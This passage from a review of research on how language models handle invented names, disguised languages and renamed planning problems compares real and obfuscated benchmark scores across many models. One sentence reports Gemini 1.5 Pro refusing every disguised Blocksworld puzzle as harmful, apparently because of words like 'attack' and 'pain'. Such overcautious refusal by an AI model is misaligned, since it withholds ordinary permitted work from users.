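The error ratio has the opposite weakness, since it magnifies small differences near the top of the scale. A fall in accuracy from 99% to 98% doubles the error rate but might come from a handful of questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 52 mistakes on the 1,200 real tasks, enough for a meaningful ratio, but a slightly better model would need a larger test.

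### Do the models recite the real answer?

If the gap arose because models recall a stored answer instead of reasoning, their wrong answers would match the real facts. A model asked about Velanthor, for example, would give the number of years between the real events in the country that Velanthor replaced. The tester could then recognise where the wrong answer came from.

Tighidet and colleagues measured the shortcut rate, the share of failed answers that repeat the real-world fact. For reasoning questions, it ranged from 1.0% to 3.2% across the nine models. The invented names may not have prompted the models to recall the real facts, so the team also tested four models with the real names kept and only the numbers and dates changed. The shortcut rates were still between 1.95% and 3.22%.

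These percentages may be lower than the share of all failures that repeated the real fact. An appendix describes the rate as an average over questions, with a question counted as zero if it had no failures, and the main results fit that method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 325 of 3,000 attempts at the 300 reasoning questions whose answers changed, and its rate was 2.01%. Averaged over 300 questions, that is equivalent to about six questions on which every failure repeated the real fact. Each question has ten versions, so at most about 60 of the 325 failures, or 19%, can have been real-world answers. The limit is lower for the other eight models. In the test that kept the real names, it is about 28% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so even at these limits most failures were not real-world answers.

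Memory could also help in a way this measure would miss. Suppose a model misreads a date in a real article but corrects the mistake because the date conflicts with facts it learned in training. In the invented version, it makes the same mistake but has no learned facts to check the date against. The wrong answer would then be an ordinary reading error, unrelated to the real fact, even though the gap between the two versions would still come from memory.

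Tighidet and colleagues found no clear relationship between the size of the gap and how often the names in a document appeared in OLMo-3-7B-Think's training data. The correlation was −0.10, with a margin of error that included zero. If memory helps, one might expect a larger gap for documents about the most widely discussed subjects, but an average count per document is a crude measure of what a model knows.

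### Half-invented documents and longer reasoning

Tighidet and colleagues also tested documents in which only some of the names and values, from 10% to 90%, were replaced. For six of the seven models in this test, accuracy was lowest when 50% to 80% of the details were invented, then rose slightly as more were replaced. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 91.88% at 80% replacement and scored 92.30% with everything replaced.

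A plausible reason is that a half-invented document contradicts what the model knows. If a document gives an invented date for a real astronaut's flight, the familiar name may lead the model to recall the true date, which can't happen with an invented astronaut. But the recoveries were only 0.42 to 0.87 points, and Tighidet and colleagues note that they do not establish statistical significance or a cause. The evidence for the fall from real to invented documents is much stronger than the evidence for the dip at half-invented ones.

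More reasoning did little to close the gap. GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how long it reasons before answering:

| Reasoning effort | Real (%) | Invented (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90.75 | 87.65 | 3.10 |
| Medium | 94.25 | 89.90 | 4.35 |
| High | 92.67 | 88.31 | 4.36 |

Medium effort raised both scores, and high effort lowered them again, but the gap between them did not change significantly. Results were similar for two versions of OLMo-3-7B, one trained to write out a chain of thought and one not. On reasoning questions, the chain-of-thought version scored 15.0 points higher with real documents and 12.6 points higher with invented ones. Longer reasoning therefore helped at least as much with familiar material as with invented material. Both comparisons used small models, so they don't show how much a frontier model would gain from reasoning at length.

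### Two parallel worlds

In MemoReason, the model is given the relevant document. *SynthWorlds* (2025, ICLR 2026) studies what happens when the model must find the information first. Gu, Bhat and colleagues built two collections of linked pages with the same structure, one about real things and one about invented things.

They started from a densely connected part of Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples such as "Ryan Reynolds, born in, Vancouver". A language model then replaced each proper name with an invented one that suited the same type of thing and preserved any links between names. Vancouver became Metronis, and George Vancouver, after whom the city is named, became Altheon Metronis. All dates moved forward by 39 years, so the novelist Robert Silverberg, born in 1935, became Yardley Raleth Quor, born in 1974.

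A model wrote the invented page first, because it had no information about Quor that it could add by accident. The real names were added afterwards. As a final check, Gu and colleagues told a model that each invented page disguised a real subject and asked it to guess which. They discarded every page whose subject it identified.

Each world has 6,290 pages according to the paper's table of statistics, but 6,920 according to its introduction. The smaller number is probably right, because the table's figures for links per page and link density imply roughly 6,350 pages. Together the pages cover about 161,000 facts.

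Gu and colleagues call the familiarity gap the "knowledge advantage gap" and define it as performance in the real world minus performance in the synthetic one (P_R − P_S). They measured it on 1,200 multi-hop questions and 1,000 navigation tasks. Each question requires facts from several pages. One example is "Where does the chairperson of Sirindhorn, Princess Royal's family live?" In the navigation tasks, the model has to get from one page to another by clicking links, within 30 steps. The results below are for GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. The question scores measure how much the words of the answer overlap with those of the correct one, from 0 to 100, and the navigation scores are success rates in percent.

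| Task | Real (P_R) | Invented (P_S) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, no documents | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| Questions, one search for documents | 49.8 | 24.4 | 25.4 |
| Questions, searching and reasoning in turns | 54.3 | 38.1 | 16.2 |
| Questions, all needed documents supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| Navigation, link names only | 50.8 | 19.8 | 31.0 |
| Navigation, full text of pages | 52.3 | 30.6 | 21.7 |

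The invented questions are practically impossible to answer without documents, so the score of 21.6 in the real world comes almost entirely from what the model learned in training. One search raised both scores but widened the gap, partly because the search system, which itself used a language model to index the pages, found fewer of the needed documents in the invented world. Its top five results included 56% of them in the real world and 45% in the invented one. When the model could search again after each step of reasoning, those figures rose to 59% and 52%, and the gap narrowed.

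When the prompt contained all the needed documents, the gap reversed. GPT-5-mini scored 2.0 points higher in the invented world, and the three other models in this comparison scored 4.9 to 10.3 points higher. Gu and colleagues suggest that knowledge of the real world had been distracting the models from the documents.

The SynthWorlds result seems to contradict MemoReason, where models given the document did worse on invented material. The choice of models can't explain the difference, because GPT-OSS-120B was tested on both. With invented details, it scored 8.0 points lower on MemoReason's reasoning questions but 9.2 points higher in SynthWorlds. One possible explanation is that part of MemoReason's gap comes from familiar wording. Its real documents are Wikipedia passages, and the models have probably seen those exact sentences in training. SynthWorlds uses newly written text in both its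 real and invented worlds, so only the real names and facts are familiar. A version of MemoReason with paraphrased real articles could test this explanation.

The scoring may also penalise a model for using correct facts from its training. One SynthWorlds question asks which conflict the German emperor William I took part in, and the expected answer is the Napoleonic Wars. A model could draw on its training to answer the Franco-Prussian War and lose the point, whereas in the invented world it can use only the page.

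In navigation, the gap was still between 9.1 and 21.7 points for the six models when they could read the full pages. Gu and colleagues could see models using some knowledge that hadn't come from those pages. On its way to the page for the Brussels metropolitan area, one model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium, so Ghent's page probably links to pages about Belgian geography, though no page it had visited mentioned Belgium. When GPT-5-mini saw only link names, 48% of its steps mentioned something it had not read on any page, compared with 35% when the full text was available.

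Using knowledge this way is reasonable, and a person would do the same, but it means the success rate on real pages depends on the model already knowing roughly how the subjects connect. The model would have much less of this knowledge for a company's internal documents, which are full of project names and staff that appear nowhere on the public web.

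## Can models work out an invented language?

A document with invented names, such as Velanthor, is still in English, with English grammar and mostly English words. Other tests change the language itself, from a single made-up word to a whole vocabulary and grammar, to see whether a model can figure out how it works.

### New words for plurals, verbs and pictures

*Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* follows Berko's experiment most closely. It tested six models and 160 people on the plurals of invented words in English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek. BERT, a much older model, failed in every language, but the other five did about as well as people. Four of them got every Spanish item right, while people got 95.7% right, and in English the models beat the human average of 84.8%. Models and people also made some of the same errors, sometimes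 giving "sungi" as the plural of "sungus" when only "sunguses" counted as correct.

The test was fairly easy, though. The instructions included a solved example, "glorps", and the invented words were close to real ones. A model that connects "rospital" with "hospital" can copy the ending of "hospitals" without using a general rule. The finding about community size also rests on only four languages, and it uses the number of speakers as a proxy for the amount of training text, which is unknown.

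*Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) used invented verbs that are harder to match with real ones. Some Spanish verbs, such as *poner* ("to put"), have two stems. One appears in *pongo* ("I put") and the subjunctive *pongas*, and the other in *pones* ("you put"). In an earlier experiment, 107 Spanish speakers saw two forms of an invented verb with two stems, such as *bus-* and *but-*, and had to produce a third. The 2026 study gave the same 15 verbs to small networks trained on Spanish verb forms. The networks had learned the real irregular pattern, but none extended it to the invented verbs as people did. The result may not apply to commercial language models, which are far larger.

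*Would you still call this Dax?* (Tür, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that accept images, using pictures of 90 objects with invented names. Some objects were familiar, such as a chair called a "blomwich", some combined features of familiar things, and some resembled nothing real. When the models had to name an altered picture of an object, they used the invented name least often for the familiar objects. GPT-4o mini had an especially strong preference for the ordinary word. Children are similarly reluctant to accept a second name for something they can already name.

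The models also applied the new names too widely. As successive edits removed parts of an object or deformed its shape, people stopped accepting the name well before most of the models did. Some of this may come from a general tendency to agree. When Tür and colleagues showed one model, Qwen2-VL, two completely different objects, it agreed in 30% of cases that both could have the same name.

### How to disguise a language without ruining the puzzle

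Inventing a whole language takes much more work than inventing a few words, because the parts have to fit together. In LingOly-TOO, Khouja and colleagues disguised real languages. They took 82 puzzles, with 1,005 sub-questions, from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad. They removed the name of each language and any hints about where people speak it, then replaced its letters consistently throughout the puzzle. Most puzzles have six disguised versions, and the full set, including the originals, has 6,995 sub-questions.

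A random shuffle of the letters would ruin many of the puzzles. One puzzle is about a Turkish suffix that means "without", like "-less" in English. *Ev* ("house") becomes *evsiz* ("homeless"), and *son* ("end") becomes *sonsuz* ("endless"). The suffix has four forms, and the word's last vowel determines which one to use.

The eight Turkish vowels form four pairs: e and i, o and u, ö and ü, a and ı. Speakers pronounce both vowels in a pair with the same lip shape and the tongue about equally far forward or back. The vowel in the suffix always comes from the same pair as the vowel before it. The table compares a substitution that keeps the pairs together with one that breaks them up. The consonants are unchanged to make the example easier to read.

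| Real Turkish | Pairs kept together | Pairs broken up |
|---|---|---|
| after e or i: -siz | after o or u: -suz | after o or ü: -süz |
| after o or u: -suz | after ö or ü: -süz | after a or i: -siz |
| after ö or ü: -süz | after a or ı: -sız | after e or ı: -sız |
| after a or ı: -sız | after e or i: -siz | after ö or u: -suz |

In the middle column, e becomes o and i becomes u, so *evsiz* turns into *ovsuz*. The two vowels still belong to the same pair, and a solver can find the rule by noticing which vowels sound alike. In the right-hand column, e becomes o but i becomes ü, so *evsiz* turns into *ovsüz*. The suffix still changes consistently, but the groups of vowels are now arbitrary. A solver who has seen what follows o cannot predict what follows ü. Of the 40,320 ways to arrange eight vowels, only 24, including the original, keep the pairs intact and in order.

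Each puzzle needed its own list of permitted substitutions because some words had to keep their spelling. In a puzzle about Taa, for example, *bòkòsè* was left unchanged because many contestants had started by guessing that it meant "box". Two medallists from the International Linguistics Olympiad checked a sample of the obfuscated puzzles and confirmed that they could still be solved with the same reasoning.

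The disguise changes a language's words but not its grammar. The middle column of the table contains the same four rules as the first, so a model that recognised the pattern could still use what it learned about Turkish vowels. The English half of each puzzle also stays almost unchanged, so a model that had seen the published solution might recognise the puzzle and recall how the grammar works, even though it could no longer copy the answers.

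Familiar grammar does seem to help. In *UNVEILING*, Choudhary, Srivatsa and colleagues (2025) labelled the grammatical features of 64 olympiad-style puzzles and compared them with the scores of ten models, the newest from 2024. The models did better when a puzzle's features also occur in English and worse when its words contain many meaningful parts. Every model fully solved a puzzle in Engenni, which doesn't build words this way, while none solved more than one question in Ayutla Mixe, which does so a lot. Marking the boundaries between the parts raised the better models' scores.

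### What happens to the scores

Khouja and colleagues gave credit only for exact answers, because a near miss can come from wrong reasoning. For example, *kahma* means "iguana" in Ulwa, and the marker *-mana-* goes inside the word to make *kahmanama*, "your iguana" when speaking to several people. Claude Opus 4.1 answered *kahmana*, which has most of the right letters but uses the wrong form of the marker and puts it in the wrong place.

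On a scale from 0 to 1, the best models scored about 0.59 on the original puzzles. GPT-5 had the best score on the obfuscated ones, 0.48. It scored 0.81 on the easiest obfuscated puzzles but only about 0.31 on the hardest. Reasoning at length helped. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.44 with extended thinking and 0.30 without it.

Scores fell most for languages that the models probably knew well. The drop was 0.59 for the Japanese and Finnish puzzles and 0.57 for the Italian one. Across the two hardest levels, languages with more speakers had significantly larger drops. The number of speakers is only a rough guide to how much text exists in a language, though. Finnish has only a few million speakers, but its drop was among the largest.

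Khouja and colleagues tested whether the changed spelling hid the real languages by giving GPT-4o the puzzles without the necessary clues, as in the Welsh example. Across all the puzzles, GPT-4o scored 0.08 on the originals and 0.02 on the obfuscated versions. Excluding the answers that are easiest to guess, such as single digits, the scores were 0.07 and 0.01. Knowledge of the real languages was therefore almost useless once the spelling had changed.

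This result also counts in the models' favour, because if guessing and prior knowledge score almost nothing on obfuscated puzzles, most of GPT-5's score of 0.48 must come from using the clues. GPT-5 probably knows more languages than GPT-4o, but the respelled words are equally new to both.

When only the worst version of each question counts, GPT-5's score falls from 0.48 to 0.29. Khouja and colleagues take this as evidence that the models' reasoning is brittle. But the worst of several attempts will be lower than the average even if the spelling makes no difference, because a model's answers vary from run to run. It would be fairer to compare 0.29 with the score from giving the model the same spelling several times and keeping the worst result for each question. Still, 60% of GPT-5's score held up under every spelling.

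### Knowing the language or remembering the puzzle

Obfuscation makes both knowledge of a language and memory of a published solution much less useful, so the drop in score does not show which of them had helped.

Khouja and colleagues separated the two with five puzzles from the 2025 olympiad that were not yet online. The models could not have memorised these puzzles, but they might still know the languages. If memory of the published puzzles caused the whole drop, it should disappear here. It did not:

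| Model | Original spelling | Obfuscated | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.16 | 0.09 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.25 | 0.15 | 40% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 0.25 | 0.20 | 20% |
| o3-mini (high effort) | 0.10 | 0.08 | 20% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost a fifth of its score when the five unpublished puzzles were obfuscated, about the same proportion as the best models lost on the main benchmark. Memorised solutions therefore cannot be the only cause, and the most likely other cause is knowledge of the languages. But five puzzles are too few to rule out that memorised solutions contributed to the larger drops on the published puzzles. Some of the drop may also come from the odd spelling itself, since people in a trial did slightly worse on obfuscated puzzles too.

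### Gold-medal scores in 2026

The newest models in the LingOly-TOO paper date from 2025. The closest evidence about later models comes from *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026), which tested models on the five individual problems of the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad before the problems were published. Olympiad jury members graded five sets of answers by the rules they use for students, which include marks for explaining the grammar.

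Claude Opus 4.8 earned 79.5 points, above the lowest gold medal score of 70, and would have placed fourth among the 255 contestants. Gemini 3.6 Flash earned 60.5, in the silver range. The best answers from four mid-size open models together earned 20.3, and at least half of the contestants scored higher. The best models no longer fit the description by Khouja and colleagues, who wrote that this kind of reasoning "remains an open challenge to frontier models".

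The problems had their original spelling, so prior knowledge could have helped the models. Sánchez and colleagues tested this by removing the names of the languages and the background information. On a 100-point automatic score, Claude Opus 4.8 lost 3.0 points and GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.6. None of the seven models in this test had a significant change in score, and Sánchez and colleagues conclude that prior knowledge did not help significantly.

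That conclusion needs some caution, because the margin of error for Claude Opus 4.8 ran from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 10, so the test could have missed a drop as large as the one in LingOly-TOO. Removing a language's name also disguises it less than changing its spelling does. In a separate quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol picked out real words of the five languages 75% of the time, against 25% for guessing. But very little text exists in any of these languages, which include Komnzo and Yélî Dnye, so there was little for a model to know.

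The jury noticed that the models tended to work question by question, whereas students more often built a single analysis of the whole language. In the Yélî Dnye problem, Gemini 3.6 Flash first explained the words for objects with a false theory about colour terms. When later asked directly how the colour terms are formed, it gave the standard explanation. Marking only final answers would not reveal this inconsistency.

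### Languages that people have already built

Constructed languages such as Esperanto and Klingon don't count as invented stimuli for these tests, because a model may have seen them in training. Their dictionaries and fan sites have been online for years.

*ConlangBench* (Jeong, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on translating between English and 21 invented languages. Some borrow their vocabulary. In Interlingua, "All human beings are born free" begins *Tote le esseres human nasce libere*, which a reader of French or Spanish can nearly follow. The Kotava version begins *Kot ayik sokoblir nuyaf*, which resembles no natural language. The score, from 0 to 100, measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. When translating into English, the open models averaged 35.2 for languages with borrowed vocabulary and 14.5 for those with words made from scratch.

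The models received no grammar or example sentences, so these scores mostly measure what they had learned in training. They also answered without extended reasoning. Dictionary entries helped more where the vocabulary was unfamiliar. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained 9.8 points on average for languages made from scratch and 5.1 for the others.

Despite the low scores, models can get better at these languages with training. Jeong and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on translated sentences in eight of the languages, and its score for translating into Klingon rose from 7.9 to 56.5. Its score for Esperanto rose only from 49.5 to 54.3. The model also learned to use Toki Pona, which has about 130 words that speakers combine to describe most things. Before training, it left "eels" in English when translating "My hovercraft is full of eels". Afterwards it wrote *tomo tawa telo*, "water-moving house", for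 the hovercraft and *kala linja*, "rope fish", for the eel.

### Rules without examples

In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) gave the models rules in plain English and no examples of the language, the reverse of an olympiad puzzle. They argued against a strong version of the "stochastic parrot" view, which holds that a model only reproduces surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together.

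One of their tests checks whether unusual output could just be an echo of the prompt. They listed letter pairs that are rare in English and told the models to write a story either in ordinary English or in a language built from those pairs. Rare pairs made up 0.2% of all letter pairs in GPT-4o's typical English story and 57% in its typical invented-language story. Both prompts included the same list, so its presence cannot explain the difference.

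The two hardest tests require translation under about 15 rules at once. In the easier one, "-qw" marks the past tense in one system and the future in another, so copying the endings gives the wrong meaning. All the models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, and Qwen with its thinking mode on sometimes matched it exactly. The harder one requires an answer made mostly of digits and punctuation, with no characters in common with the prompt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen with thinking had a median similarity of 0.65, compared with 0.06 for GPT-4o and zero for two other models.

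Beating random strings is weak evidence, since a model could do it by reusing fragments of the prompt. The exact matches and Qwen's result on the harder version are much stronger evidence. Zimmerman and colleagues call their finding an existence proof that models can sometimes act on what an instruction means even when familiar patterns would lead to a different response. They do not claim that models do so reliably or think as people do.

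### Where the two readings conflict

Khouja and colleagues conclude that models often rely on shortcuts instead of genuine reasoning, while Zimmerman and colleagues conclude that models form abstractions. These conclusions can both be true, because a model that can form abstractions may still use a shortcut when one is available. The results are also more alike than the conclusions, since the stronger models in both studies partly succeeded on unfamiliar material and did worse as it became less familiar.

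Researchers disagree about what the drop means. Khouja and colleagues take it to show that scores on ordinary puzzles overstate a model's reasoning. Their data support this for 2025 models, particularly on well-known languages. But the score fell only from 0.59 to 0.48, which is poor evidence that the models were not reasoning at all. Zimmerman and colleagues see the drop as a sign that familiar forms pull a model away from rules it can represent. The successes they report are evidence against the strong parrot view, but a few successes are weak evidence of how often a model will follow an unfamiliar rule in practice.

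The two designs also test different skills, finding a rule from examples and applying a stated one. Khouja and colleagues compared the two on a small scale by giving four models expert guidance on solving two of the obfuscated puzzles. The average score rose from 0.66 to 0.76. Finding the rules was evidently part of the difficulty, but the models still got about a quarter of the answers wrong with the guidance.

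## Can models plan and deduce when the meaningful words are removed?

A planning problem states the starting situation, the goal, and what each action requires and changes. Unlike in an olympiad puzzle, the solver doesn't have to find the rules, so a tester can rename everything in the problem without removing any information the solver needs.

### One puzzle in two vocabularies

Blocksworld is a toy problem that planning researchers have used for decades. Blocks stand on a table or on top of one another, and the solver has to rearrange them into a given set of stacks. The four actions are to pick up a block from the table, put it down, stack it on another block, and unstack it. The solver can hold only one block at a time and cannot take a block that has another on top of it.

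Mystery Blocksworld is the same problem with different words for the actions and the facts they depend on. In the best-known version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "stack" becomes "overcome" and "unstack" becomes "feast". A block with nothing on it is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block in the hand is in "pain". If block C is on block A, C "craves" A. The prompt still gives every rule. For example, to attack an object, a solver needs harmony, and the object must be both a province and a planet.

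*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) gives a small problem in both forms. C starts on top of A, and B stands alone on the table. The goal is to have A on C and B on A. In the disguised version, the goal is for A to crave C and B to crave A.

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Situation afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | Feast C from A | The hand holds C |
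| Put down C | Succumb C | All three blocks are on the table |
| Pick up A | Attack A | The hand holds A |
| Stack A on C | Overcome A from C | A is on C |
| Pick up B | Attack B | The hand holds B |
| Stack B on A | Overcome B from A | B is on A, which is on C |

A reader of the first column can picture the blocks and see why C has to move first, while a reader of the second has to check each action's conditions in turn. The two versions are equally hard for a classical planner, a program that searches for a valid sequence of actions, because it doesn't use the meanings of the names.

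### From near-total failure to partial success

Early language models did badly on both versions. *PlanBench* (2022), the benchmark that made these tests popular, reported that even GPT-4 failed most of its Blocksworld tests. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested ten ordinary language models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Llama 3.1 405B had the best score on the default version, 62.6%, but no model reached 5% on Mystery Blocksworld.

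Valmeekam and colleagues also tried including a translation of the disguised words into ordinary Blocksworld terms in the prompt. GPT-4 then only had to swap the words and solve an ordinary Blocksworld problem, which it could do about a third of the time, but it still solved only 10% of the problems. It evidently had trouble combining two steps that it could often do separately. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer any of the disguised problems, on the grounds that a response would be harmful. Words such as "attack" and "pain" probably triggered the refusal, so this disguise changed more than how familiar the problem was.

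The first reasoning models did much better. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, solved 97.8% of the default problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. In case the "attack" and "feast" vocabulary had entered its training data, the researchers made a new disguised version with random strings for names, and the score fell to 37.3%. The new version also replaced the English description with formal planning notation, which earlier models had done worse with, so the further drop could be due to contamination, the notation, or both.

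In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) found a similar gap in Logistics, a domain about delivering packages. o1-preview solved 94% of the default problems and 52% of newly obfuscated ones, and its average time per problem rose from 84 to 167 seconds. Even with ordinary words, it solved only 23.6% of 110 Blocksworld problems that needed at least 20 steps. It recognised only 27% of impossible goals in ordinary Blocksworld and 16% with random names, and it wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable random-name problems impossible.

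### Frontier models in 2025 and 2026

These results are now out of date. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp first reported much higher scores in November 2025, in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, and have since added newer models. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight planning domains, and made an obfuscated version of each task by replacing every name with a random string. The tasks are far larger than the earlier ones, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld. Each model had one attempt per task and no tools, and a separate program checked every plan.

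| Model | Default tasks solved | Obfuscated tasks solved | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% |

Scorpion Maidu, a classical planner that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, solved 234 tasks with a 30-minute limit per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat it on the default tasks and nearly matched it on the obfuscated ones.

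The familiarity gap in points would again be misleading for a weak model, since GPT-4.1's gap is only 5.6 points, compared with 14.7 for GPT-5. Small differences in the table may be chance, because each model tried each task only once. Some models did better with random names than with real ones: Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport tasks, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more tasks in the Spanner domain.

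Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the obfuscated tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536. Some of its remaining failures may therefore be cases where it ran out of tokens before finishing the plan.

Its chains of thought also show that renaming does not fully hide a problem. Corrêa and colleagues found that the model consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone: Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport. For instance, it recognised a task about pushing objects around a grid as the puzzle game Sokoban. It never identified Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

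Because the tasks were new, recognising a domain could help a model recall a strategy but not a finished answer. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often used the well-known method of moving every block to the table and building the goal from scratch. Adding up the results by domain shows that removing the meaningful words reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven both in the domains it recognised (from 104 to 97) and in the others (from 141 to 134). If recognition explained the high scores, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it did not recognise. This is only a rough check, since the domains differ in other ways and a model might use a familiar structure without naming it.

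### Hard problems and hard words

A low score on a planning task can mean that the task needs a long plan or that its description is hard to read. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026), Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi tried to separate these two causes. They measured structural complexity by the length of the shortest plan, which renaming cannot change. They then replaced a growing share of the names of actions and predicates (words for facts, such as "clear" or "on") in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless tokens.

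| Names replaced | Valid plans from Qwen 2.5-72B |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The problems were the same throughout, so any real change must come from the vocabulary. The model never declined to answer. It produced more malformed actions and more actions whose conditions were not met.

The scoring makes it hard to say how much of the drop was due to bad planning. A plan failed if it used a name that was not in the renamed problem, so a model that wrote "stack" instead of its new name would fail even if its sequence of moves was right. With 40 problems, the margins of error for the scores before and after the drop also overlap slightly (52% to 80% and 26% to 55%).

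Another result in the same work is harder to reconcile with a steady effect of vocabulary. On separately generated sets of problems, Qwen 2.5-72B solved 30.0% in ordinary Blocksworld and 35.0% in Mystery Blocksworld, while the smaller Qwen 2.5-14B fell from 40.0% to zero. Debnath and colleagues don't explain this. Their experiment has a clean design, but they ran it on older open models and tested no frontier models.

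### How the choice of disguise matters

Replacing "pick up" with "attack" removes a helpful meaning and adds a misleading one. Kharlapenko and colleagues compared different renamings by giving QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, 300 four-block problems under 15 sets of names. The model solved 96% of the problems in ordinary Blocksworld and about a third with the "attack" and "feast" names.

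The model's accuracy was only 5% when the actions had gardening names ("plant", "harvest", "nurture", "prune"), but 47% when they were called "illuminate", "silence", "distill" and "divest". The researchers suggest that words are harder to set aside when they form a coherent story. In another test, accuracy was 29% with nonsense words such as "flixate" and "grample", close to the 25% average for the sets of real words. So removing the misleading meanings did not restore performance, at least with this one set of nonsense words.

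QwQ-32B scored 65% on the problems whose names were replaced with random strings, its best result on any of the disguised sets. It recognised these problems as Blocksworld and translated the names directly, using about 2,000 tokens instead of the usual 15,000 to 20,000. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that its training data contained some version of Mystery Blocksworld.

### What changes inside the model

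The same researchers examined how QwQ-32B represents the renamed actions during its chain of thought. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, called a representation, for each token. The researchers averaged the representations of each action name at successive points in the chain, then subtracted the average over all the actions to isolate what is distinctive about each one.

Picking up a block is called "attack" in one renamed version of Blocksworld and "illuminate" in another. As QwQ-32B's chain of thought went on, its representations of such matching names grew more alike, levelling off at around 7,000 tokens. By then the model had usually moved from examining single actions to building sequences of them. Its representations of different actions moved apart, and those of the renamed actions came to resemble the ones it forms while solving ordinary Blocksworld.

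This change might be a by-product of reasoning that plays no part in the solution, so the researchers intervened in the model. They took representations from late in successful chains of thought and mixed them in early in new ones, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. If h is the model's own representation of an action and v is the late one, the mixture is

h′ = (2/3)·h + (1/3)·v

which they then rescaled to the original length of h. With the "attack" and "feast" names, accuracy rose from 33% to 43%. It rose to 44% when v was an average over all the sets of names, which suggests that the useful part is not tied to particular words.

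That was the largest gain. Over the 14 sets of names other than the random strings, the shared representations raised accuracy by about 4 points on average, even counting only the best of four layers for each set. Adding random numbers in the early layers also raised accuracy. The researchers' explanation is that any disturbance in those layers weakens the word's misleading ordinary meaning.

Two further interventions turned out as expected. QwQ-32B did better when shared representations replaced those of the matching actions than when they replaced the wrong ones. Subtracting the late representations lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting mismatched ones did. But the model kept reasonable accuracy even when a single representation replaced those of every action, so it must have other ways of keeping track of the problem. The changing representations seem to explain some of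 its success, but not most of it.

QwQ-32B's base model showed similar changes when it read QwQ-32B's chains of thought. Reasoning training therefore probably did not create the ability to adapt to a new meaning. It may have helped mainly by getting the model to write enough text for the adaptation to happen.

### Deduction about things that do not exist

The ProntoQA benchmark, from *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022), removes the meaningful words from deduction problems by using fictional categories.

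In one problem, Alex is a zumpus and the question is whether Alex is hot. The premises are that every zumpus is a tumpus, every tumpus is a wumpus, every wumpus is an impus, every impus is a dumpus, and no dumpus is hot, so Alex is not hot. OpenAI's InstructGPT correctly deduced that Alex is a dumpus, but then followed another true premise, that every dumpus is a vumpus. It went on to make up a rule, returned to "Alex is a zumpus", and answered that Alex is hot. Most of its steps were valid, but after following the wrong premise it did not get back to the one it needed, that no dumpus is hot.

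Unlike ProntoQA, where a conclusion stays true once proved, *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) tests provisional conclusions, which are common in everyday reasoning. A conversation might state that a Zibber is a tool and that tools are generally made of titanium. The solver should conclude that a Zibber is made of titanium, and should withdraw that conclusion if told later in the conversation that Zibbers are an exception.

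The nonce words come from a program that learns which letters tend to follow which in lists of example words. It learns separate patterns for the beginnings, middles and ends of words, and gives unseen letter combinations a small chance of appearing. It then discards real English words and unpronounceable strings. The results include "Kitylu", "Deraw" and "Atool", though "Atool" names a kind of tool and so reveals its category. The properties, such as being made of titanium, remain in ordinary English.

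DERELAB has two kinds of revisable rule. Default rules hold unless there is an exception, and some conversations include two experts who disagree, one more reliable than the other. Inheritance rules pass a property down from a category to its subcategories unless something blocks it, and a block must not affect neighbouring branches. A program computes the correct answer after every message by following the chains of rules and letting specific information override general information. The main test has 900 conversations with 18,390 questions.

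Default rules were harder than inheritance. GPT-5.1, running without extended reasoning, answered 55% of the harder default questions correctly and 71% to 80% of the harder inheritance questions. The clearest pattern appeared when a model had just answered "yes" and then received new evidence. These are the percentages of correct answers for default rules:

| Model | New evidence supports "yes" | New evidence defeats "yes" |
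|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 87.1 | 20.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.6 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking mode | 88.1 | 87.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 99.4 | 90.7 |

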